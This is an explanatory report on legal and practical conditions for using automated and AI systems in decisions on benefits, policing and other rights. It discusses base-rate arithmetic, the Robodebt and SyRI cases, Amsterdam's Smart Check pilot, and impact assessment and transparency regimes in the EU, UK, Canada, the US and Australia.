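# Conditions for using AI in decisions that affect people's rights

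## How automated systems take part in decisions about rights

Public authorities and companies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, which prisoners count as dangerous and which streets the police patrol. Some of this software applies fixed rules written by people, such as an income limit. Much of the rest relies on machine learning. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, explains that a machine learning algorithm finds patterns in existing data and uses them to build a statistical model that makes predictions about new cases. Newer tools use generative language models to summarise a file or draft a letter. The output can be a number, a warning, a ranked list, a recommendation or the decision itself.

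The provider is the organisation that builds such a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions. The affected person is the person the decision is about, who usually neither chose the system nor operates it. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, such as a benefits agency that develops its own risk model.

### One benefit claim from start to finish

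A woman whose employer has cut her hours might claim help with her rent. The agency's software combines the answers on her form with payroll reports, tax returns, the population register and her earlier claims. Errors can arise even at this stage. If her employer reports one month's pay late, two months' wages may be recorded in the same month, and she appears to earn twice what she does. Unless somebody notices, every later step uses the wrong income.

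A model then turns the joined record into a score, say 0.83, for how closely her claim resembles earlier claims that investigators found to be wrong or fraudulent. If investigators used to look mostly at single parents, the data contain more discovered errors by single parents, so a new claimant who is a single parent scores higher regardless of her own conduct.

The score has no effect until the agency picks a threshold. The software might, for example, flag claims that score above 0.8 for investigation and pay the rest. The choice of threshold is a policy decision, and it often depends on how many investigators the agency employs. Because most claimants are honest, even a fairly accurate tool flags many honest people. Suppose 100,000 people claim and 1,000 of them cheat. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everybody else will flag 900 cheats and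 4,950 honest claimants. About 85 per cent of the people it flags are therefore honest claimants, or false positives.

The flagged file goes to a caseworker, who may see the reasons for the flag or only a red mark, and may have anywhere from five minutes to an hour to review it. The caseworker awards, reduces, suspends or refuses the benefit. The agency then enforces the decision by stopping payments, sending a debt notice, deducting money from later benefits or passing the file to prosecutors. Software often carries out these enforcement steps automatically once somebody changes the status of the claim.

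A machine can determine the outcome at several of these points, even when a human official signs the decision. The clearest case is a refusal letter that goes out before anyone has read the file. If the agency suspends payment as soon as a flag appears, the claimant can miss her rent even if a caseworker clears her three weeks later. A caseworker who has only the score can do little more than repeat it. Others have better information but follow the score anyway, a tendency known as automation bias. A wrong balance in the debt system can lead to deductions long after an official decided the claim correctly.

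The law distinguishes decision support from solely automated decisions. Decision support provides a score, flag, ranking, summary or recommendation to a person who formally decides. A solely automated decision has a legal or similarly serious effect and involves no meaningful human participation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the same two-part test in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The strictest data protection rules apply only to solely automated decisions, which gives deployers a reason to describe their systems as decision support.

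### The rights at stake

The rent claim directly involves the right to social security, but it also affects several other rights. The agency gathers and combines personal records, which affects the claimant's privacy. If the score runs higher for one ethnic group or for single parents without good reason, she has grounds for an equality complaint. Fair procedure means that she can learn the case against her and answer it before the agency acts, and an effective remedy means that somebody can correct the decision afterwards. Decisions in policing and prisons also affect the right to liberty.

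The Joint Committee on Human Rights focused on equality, privacy and effective remedy. Its witnesses described systems whose profiling of prisoners disproportionately affects Black and Minority Ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Biased scoring of applications for permits or licences can also effectively shut certain groups out of public services, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

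Systems used in decisions about rights differ from other software that makes mistakes with personal data, partly because the people affected are in a weaker position. Someone who dislikes a shopping site's recommendations can ignore them or go elsewhere, but a claimant who needs rent money has only one agency to apply to. That agency also holds the records and the score, and it can stop payment. The claimant has only a letter, and often does not know there is a score to ask about.

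Automated systems can also repeat one error across many cases. A caseworker who misreads payslips harms the claimants they handle, but a faulty payroll match affects every claimant whose employer reported late, perhaps on the same night. Each claimant sees only an individual problem. For this reason, the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that harm from AI may occur very quickly and at a huge scale.

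The deployer has power over the claimant but may have little over the provider. The committee found that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. A local council that buys a scoring tool may be unable to explain a score even when it wants to.

### The case for automation

The fair comparison for an automated system is with officials working without one, who also make serious errors. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had an 88 per cent chance of success before one judge and 5 per cent before another. Differences in the cases can hardly explain a gap that wide. Hiring decisions also show racial bias. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha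 and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to American employers, and those with typically white names drew about 50 per cent more calls than equivalent CVs with typically Black names.

Software applies the same rule to the same facts every time, and it can pay a simple claim the same day, which matters to somebody with rent due. It can also be tested in a way that a caseworker can't. A researcher can run ten thousand files through a model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results.

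There is evidence that models can predict better than officials do. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with those of a model that ranked defendants by risk. In the simulation, following the ranking could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent with no increase in the misconduct that bail is meant to prevent, chiefly failure to appear in court. This is a strong result, but it assumes that judges would follow the ranking. It also concerns an outcome that courts record reliably. Benefit fraud is harder to predict, since an agency learns about it mainly from the claims it chose to investigate. Consistency is also worth having only when the rule is right, because a wrong rule applied consistently harms everyone subject to it.

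The argument for automation is strongest for simple claims that the software approves, where a mistaken approval costs public money and the claimant keeps the benefit. It is much weaker for refusals, debts and accusations of fraud. Most of the legal safeguards concern these decisions.

### Which laws bind today

Data protection law already governs solely automated decisions in the EU and the UK. The EU AI Act's main duties for systems used in decisions about people's rights do not yet apply, and the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence is not in force.

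Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where the deployer relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency in an EU country would normally rely on the second exception, so it would need a statute that permits software to refuse claims. If a caseworker takes a meaningful part in the refusal, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does.

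The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A deployer may now take solely automated decisions more freely, provided that it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for especially sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claim still gets more protection than a rent claim. The articles are already binding, but the ICO's detailed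 interpretation of them is less settled. It published the draft guidance for consultation in March, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November, it still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates systems according to their risk, whether or not a human signs the decision. It prohibits some practices, including social scoring and predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. It classes some other uses as high-risk and imposes duties on their providers and deployers, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the system's impact before using it. Some systems have only transparency duties, and most others have few obligations.

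The high-risk uses that matter most here appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits and the credit scoring of individuals
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

The list covers systems that evaluate whether the rent claimant is eligible, or that an agency uses to reduce or reclaim her benefit. It less clearly covers a fraud score that only triggers an investigation. The Act exempts listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. It also does not cover software that only executes rules written by humans, such as a crude debt calculator, even though such software can do great damage.

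The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Binding in early December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
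| New prohibitions on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |

Systems already in use have longer to comply with the high-risk duties. If a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A benefits agency could therefore run an existing eligibility model for more than three and a half years from now before the duties apply to it.

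In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing written for the European Parliament before the final vote, Niestadt (2026) describes sharp disagreement over the delay. Industry groups wanted it, and some wanted a longer one. The consumer organisation BEUC objected, and civil society groups had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act at all. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but did not carry out a separate impact assessment of its proposal.

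The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies. It enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by the organisation's member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. The UK and the United States have signed the convention but not ratified it. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so its ratification does not make the Act's postponed duties apply any sooner.

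### The UK committee's verdict

On 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published the fullest recent official assessment of whether such laws suffice. It concluded that they do not, at least in the UK. According to the UK Parliament's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), existing law applies mainly when somebody deploys a system and mostly does not cover its designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one they consider too dangerous. Computer Weekly reported in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none works solely on it.

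The committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a single statutory regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before use, everyone in the supply chain would have to investigate the risks to rights, and deployers would have to tell people when AI plays a part in significant decisions. The committee also held that having a human present is not enough to make human involvement meaningful. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the committee's 59 findings.

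None of this has legal force unless the government and Parliament act on it. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners wrote to the Prime Minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

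## Deciding whether a system may be used: legal authority, proportionality and testing

The UK committee wants high-risk systems to need approval before use. Whoever gives that approval, whether a regulator or the agency itself, has five questions to settle:

1. Does the law allow the agency to make this decision in this way?
2. Is the system necessary, and does what it achieves justify the intrusion?
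3. Does it work?
4. For whom does it fail?
5. Who can stop it?

The question of legal authority comes first because making a system more accurate does not make its decisions lawful if it lacks that authority. Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked legal authority, and government lawyers had pointed this out before it began.

### Robodebt: a calculation without a legal basis

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a programme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. It involved no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. Software took a person's annual earnings from tax office records, spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher,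 the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they failed to, it demanded money back.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. He then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he receives unemployment benefit and truthfully reports no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for Australia's July-to-June financial year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The software compares this A$1,000 with the zero he reported for each fortnight on benefits, and flags 13 apparent false reports.

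In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, he would have been entitled to only A$50. The department would therefore claim back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, even though he owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people who move on and off benefits do not. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official 2014 statistics showing that around 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. It also quotes a former student whose case closely resembles the example. The student worked full-time for six months, then studied on a student benefit, and the earnings were averaged over the whole year.

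The debts were unlawful partly because Australia's Social Security Act 1991 ties the benefit to income in particular fortnights. A royal commission, the public inquiry that later examined the scheme, concluded that averaging did not follow the Act's method of calculation. Averaging also did not prove that a debt existed, because a debt exists only if the agency paid too much, and an annual total does not show what somebody earned in a given fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action by recipients in the Federal Court of Australia, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis to raise, demand or recover debts based on averaged tax data.

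Australian social security law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions. But the Act did not permit the calculation itself, so a debt would have been just as unlawful if a caseworker had worked it out by hand. An agency therefore has to check both that it may use a machine and that the machine applies the right legal test.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Whoever claims that a debt exists normally has to prove it, but the department treated the average as correct unless the recipient produced evidence against it. Because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, recipients sometimes needed evidence about jobs that had ended years before. Someone whose employer had closed, or who had moved and never received the letter, could end up with a debt because they did not answer. The department had legal powers to request payroll records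 from employers, but using them took staff time. Leaving that work to recipients made it feasible to pursue people on this scale.

According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The class action led to a settlement and later to a second one, which Justice Beach considered in a June 2026 judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

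### What happened to the legal advice

The Human Services department ran the scheme, while the Social Services department was responsible for policy and legislation. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, from the law society of New South Wales, reports that Social Services' lawyers told it in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The proposal that went to the Cabinet's budget committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it.

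The government had further chances to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 after a wave of public criticism. The Royal Commission found that a Social Services official withheld the 2014 advice when first meeting the Ombudsman's staff. The department later handed it over with an explanation that falsely suggested the advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation, and the department resumed it after a pause. Members of the administrative appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. An outside law firm reached a similar view in a 2018 draft, which the department never had finalised. The government abandoned debts based solely on averaging only after its Solicitor-General advised in September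 2019 that aspects of the method did not comply with the law.

Catherine Holmes, who led the robodebt inquiry, wrote in the preface of "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She called the departments' in-house legal teams "compromised" (Neilson, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, 2023). In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

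So a government lawyer had answered the first question correctly before launch, but the people who approved the scheme did not receive the answer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed this problem in several of its 57 recommendations. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful. Any legal advice on the point should accompany the proposal to other agencies and to Cabinet ministers, with a note on whether the government's central legal office agrees. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

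### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission also urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It wanted a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, business rules and algorithms published so that independent experts could examine them, and a public body to monitor and audit the systems. More than three years later, Australia has no such law.

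The Attorney-General's Department's consultation, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), received more than 40 submissions between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026, ministers listed a framework for federal agencies' automated decisions among their AI priorities (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). It is unclear whether the framework will be a statute. The industry minister spoke of transparency and a code of practice across the public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. The government also plans national AI legislation for early 2027, but the outline in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) covers requirements for large data centres and does not mention automated decisions.

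Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated decision-making on 7 September 2026. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as a single standard for the whole of government, with transparency about where agencies automate, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. A machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), adds that agencies would have to assess risks before automating and that the bill would generally prevent them from automating discretionary judgements. In late November, OPAX listed the bill as still before parliament, with no stage recorded after the day it was introduced.

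For now, much of the relevant guidance is in *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written by OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, for officials who commission new legislation. Under the note, a system needs express legislative authority if it makes the decision itself, and the law must name, by position or title, a person who bears ultimate responsibility. The note distinguishes decisions with objective criteria from those that call for judgement, such as whether someone is "a fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. It says officials should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a provision that automates decisions that call for judgement.

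That distinction is sensible, but the note does not bind agencies, and it is relevant only to those that already think they need a bill. Robodebt's designers went ahead without one. From 10 December 2026, according to the Attorney-General's Department, organisations covered by the privacy principles must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. This duty is binding, but it concerns disclosure and does not determine whether an agency may automate a decision.

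### Necessity and proportionality: the SyRI judgment

Where human rights law applies, a state needs more than a statute to justify using a system. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Courts ask whether the problem is serious enough, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

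The District Court of The Hague applied that test to a welfare system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) in *NJCM and others v the Netherlands*, decided on 5 February 2020. Dutch law allowed authorities to pool 17 categories of data about residents, including work, taxes, property, debts and benefits. A risk model then flagged people for investigation for possible fraud, and the authorities could keep the risk reports for up to two years. The authorities used SyRI in particular neighbourhoods, many of them poor. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two citizens challenged the legislation.

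The court agreed with the government that fraud damages public support for the welfare state and that the authorities may use new technology to fight it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check how SyRI worked or whether it singled out people for being poor or having an immigrant background. Residents also could not defend themselves against reports that nobody had to tell them about. The court held that the law failed to strike a fair balance and so violated Article 8, and it declared the SyRI provisions non-binding. The government did not appeal.

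To show proportionality under the judgment, a deployer must let someone outside verify its claim that the benefit is large enough to justify the intrusion. SyRI's benefit was also doubtful, since the newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that the system had not yet caught a single fraudster. The court did not say whether a fully disclosed SyRI would have passed, so the ruling gives little guidance to an agency that publishes its model but still combines 17 kinds of data.

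### Does it work? The arithmetic of rare events

An agency has to know how well a system performs before it can weigh the benefit against the intrusion, and a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of this. The rent-benefit tool described earlier caught 90 per cent of the people who cheated, but about 85 per cent of the people it flagged were honest.

Suppose a second system catches only 80 per cent of breaches. As before, there are 100,000 claimants, 1 per cent of them are in breach, and 5 per cent of the innocent are flagged. The system flags 800 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so 86 per cent of the 5,750 people flagged are innocent. This share is close to the first system's because innocent claimants outnumber those in breach by 99 to 1.

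In general, if *p* is the share of people in breach (the base rate), *s* the share of breaches caught and *f* the share of innocent people flagged, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table varies one figure at a time.

| Scenario, per 100,000 claimants | Correct flags | False flags | Innocent share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% in breach, 80% caught, 5% of innocent flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 86% |
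| The system catches every breach | 1,000 | 4,950 | 83% |
| It flags only 1% of the innocent | 800 | 990 | 55% |
| 10% of claimants are in breach | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |

The system in the first row classifies almost 95 per cent of claimants correctly, which is lower than the 99 per cent that a program would achieve by never flagging anybody.

The system can still be useful for choosing which files to read first. Investigators who picked 5,750 files at random would expect to find about 58 breaches, whereas the 5,750 files the system flags contain 800, nearly 14 times as many. But a flag is very weak evidence against a particular claimant, because it has only about a 14 per cent chance of being right. Whether the system is proportionate therefore depends on what follows a flag. Having a caseworker reread the form would place little burden on the 4,950 claimants wrongly flagged, but suspending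 their payments would place a large one on them. Agencies should test experimentally how well reviewers separate the two groups, and should not assume in advance that reviewers will catch every error.

An agency learns about breaches mainly from its own investigations, so a test should also have investigators check a random sample of claims that the system did not flag, without telling them which claims were flagged. Otherwise the agency cannot know how many breaches it missed, and the system may seem accurate only because its flags match the agency's past suspicions.

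Reasonable choices in setting up a generative model can also change individual results while barely changing the average. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight plausible configurations. Agreement with human coders stayed between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions got different labels depending on the configuration. For another 191 questions, all eight configurations produced the same label, but it differed from the human one. The same rule for sending uncertain answers to a human flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of answers.

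The experiment classified parliamentary questions, so its percentages do not apply to benefit claims, but its lesson about testing does. If two defensible versions of a tool treat a quarter of cases differently, an agency needs a reason other than similar accuracy for choosing one of them. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance and found that they call for testing but leave important choices, including the thresholds for acceptable results, to providers and public bodies.

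### For whom does it fail?

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose that a fifth of the 99,000 innocent claimants are immigrants, and that the system wrongly flags 9 per cent of these 19,800 people and 4 per cent of the other 79,200. This produces 1,782 false flags among immigrants and 3,168 among the rest, so the total is still 4,950, or 5 per cent. But an innocent immigrant is more than twice as likely as other innocent claimants to face an investigation, and the agency will notice only if it counts the groups separately.

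Removing nationality from the data may not fix the problem, since other facts, such as the number of past addresses, may stand in for it. The agency also has to choose what equal treatment means. Suppose that 1 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another are in breach, and that in both groups the system catches 80 per cent of breaches and flags 5 per cent of innocent people. Then 86 per cent of flagged people in the first group are innocent, against 75 per cent in the second. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot equalise all of these measures at once. Deciding which inequality matters most is a political choice that a data scientist should not make alone.

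### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do all of this properly when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications likely to contain errors and send them to an investigator before payment began. Catching a mistake early would also spare the applicant a debt later. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) had access to the model and the city's internal records for *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

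Smart Check's design was cautious. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, over less transparent models. They brought in outside reviewers and consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates.

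The next step was to test the model for bias on past data. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, probably because it had learned from earlier investigations. The developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, and the gap shrank. The model now looked useful and reasonably fair on past data.

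In the live pilot in 2023, Smart Check flagged more applications than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Some of that reversal may be chance, because a few months of applications leave small numbers in each group. But the city could no longer justify saying that Smart Check was either fairer or more effective than the existing process, and it ended the project that November.

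City officials had argued that caseworkers have biases too, and that a model's bias can at least be measured and corrected. By their reasoning, the pilot succeeded because it tested the tool under real conditions and the city decided not to adopt it when it fell short, which few agencies can claim to have done.

Critics concluded instead that the project's aim was wrong and that better data would not have changed that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected before the pilot that the project had fundamental problems no adjustment could fix. The Participation Council also opposed it. Its members objected to a system that began from suspicion of people asking for help, and they had fresh memories of the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

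Both readings are partly right. The pilot showed the value of live testing, because historical data had given the wrong answer. But the people Smart Check would assess had opposed it when the city consulted them before the pilot. They had no power to stop the project, and the city went on to test it on real applicants.

### Who can stop it?

A reviewer may need to set aside a single result, and somebody may need to switch off the whole system. In Australia, aged-care assessors use a digital tool whose results they cannot replace, even when they judge an outcome clinically inappropriate. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found this way of administering the system unreasonable, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances.

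Suspending a system protects people only if someone must prove that its faults have been fixed before it resumes. Australia began suspending some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to implement the policy correctly. In October 2026 the responsible department confirmed that these penalties would resume the following week, with IT changes and better staff training. Advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

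The main tool for addressing all five questions before launch is the impact assessment, a written analysis of whose rights a system may harm and how the deployer will prevent that harm. Three official versions differ most in who reads the assessment and whether anyone can refuse permission to use the system.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and what harm could follow. It must also set out its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty starts in December 2027, with the other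 Annex III rules. The amending law of July 2026 also introduced "greater allowances" for these assessments, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Canada has required its Algorithmic Impact Assessment for federal administrative decisions since 2020. Officials complete a long questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The answers produce a score and an impact level from I to IV, and the level determines which safeguards are required. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

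A weakness of the scoring is that a department fills in the form itself and gets 15 per cent off its risk score if it reports at least 80 per cent of the possible safeguards. This discount can move a system from level III to level II, where the final decision no longer needs a human. For example, it lowers a raw score of 58 per cent, which is in level III, to about 49 per cent, which is in level II.

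In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefit, data quality, potential effects and costs. Someone outside the development team must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. The other minimum practices are monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a route of appeal. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also contained an explicit instruction to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

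| Instrument | Is the assessment public? | Can it stop a launch? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Not in full. Under the Act as adopted, public authorities enter a summary in an EU database, with a non-public section for policing and migration. | Not by itself. The deployer notifies the supervisory authority but does not need its approval. |
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Yes, before the system goes into use. | Sometimes. Level III needs approval from the department's head, level IV from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. |
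| US, memorandum M-25-21 | No general duty to publish it. Agencies publish lists of AI uses and summaries of waivers. | Yes, in principle. Agencies must stop non-compliant uses, but their own chief AI officer can grant a waiver. |

The Canadian level IV rule is the only one of these that regularly gives the decision to someone outside the department that wants the system. A similar rule is already in force in European data protection law. If a deployer's data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the deployer cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting, and the regulator can prohibit the processing. But the deployer judges how much risk remains, so it also decides whether to consult.

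There is not much evidence that assessments change decisions. The most useful comparison predates these instruments. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares privacy impact assessments of similar radio-chip technology at two American departments, the State Department for passports and Homeland Security for border control. The State Department's assessment was perfunctory, while Homeland Security examined privacy far more seriously. Since both departments had the same legal duty, Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had its own expertise and standing, and to the outside scrutiny the department faced. This explanation is plausible, though two cases cannot prove it.

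Courts can also act when an assessment is inadequate. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled a police force's use of live facial recognition unlawful. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, the data protection impact assessment was deficient, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling made the force revise its policies before it resumed using the technology, which is more than most assessments achieve, but it came only after a member of the public had gone to court over a system already in use.

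## Transparency: public disclosure, notice and individual explanation

Ed Bridges could take South Wales Police to court because the force used its facial recognition cameras openly, but the woman who claimed help with her rent may never learn that a score played any part in the decision to refuse her.

When an agency uses a fraud model, "transparency" can mean four things that might help a claimant: public disclosure, notice, explanation and access to evidence. Public disclosure means the agency tells everyone that it uses the model. Journalists, researchers and campaigners can then ask questions about it, but a claimant who reads their work still doesn't know whether the model flagged her. Notice means the agency tells her that it used the model on her claim, so she knows there is something to challenge, but not what went wrong. An explanation gives her the reasons for her own result, for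 example that payroll records show twice her real income. That may be enough to correct a simple mistake, but the explanation comes from the agency whose decision she doubts, and she can't tell from it whether the model works well. To find that out, she needs evidence, such as the data on file, the scoring rules, the test results or a chance for an expert to run the model.

### Public registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that an authority uses. The Netherlands has a national one, and some Dutch cities keep their own. The UK has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in and publish on the government's website. The EU plans a database of high-risk systems under the AI Act.

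| Register | Who publishes | What an entry covers | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies, under government policy | Purpose, data, legal basis, human role, impact assessments | Many systems were missing when auditors checked in 2024 |
| UK recording standard | Central departments and some of their agencies, under government policy | Purpose, supplier, data, human role, risks | Councils and police forces take part voluntarily, and there are exemptions, for example for security |
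| EU database, from 2 December 2027 | Providers of Annex III systems, and public authorities that use them | Purpose, data and operating logic in brief, with summaries of authorities' impact assessments | Private deployers do not register their use, and entries on policing, migration and border control are not public |

The Dutch and British registers also accept software that only executes rules written by people, which the AI Act excludes. A system like Robodebt could therefore appear in a Dutch register but not in the European one.

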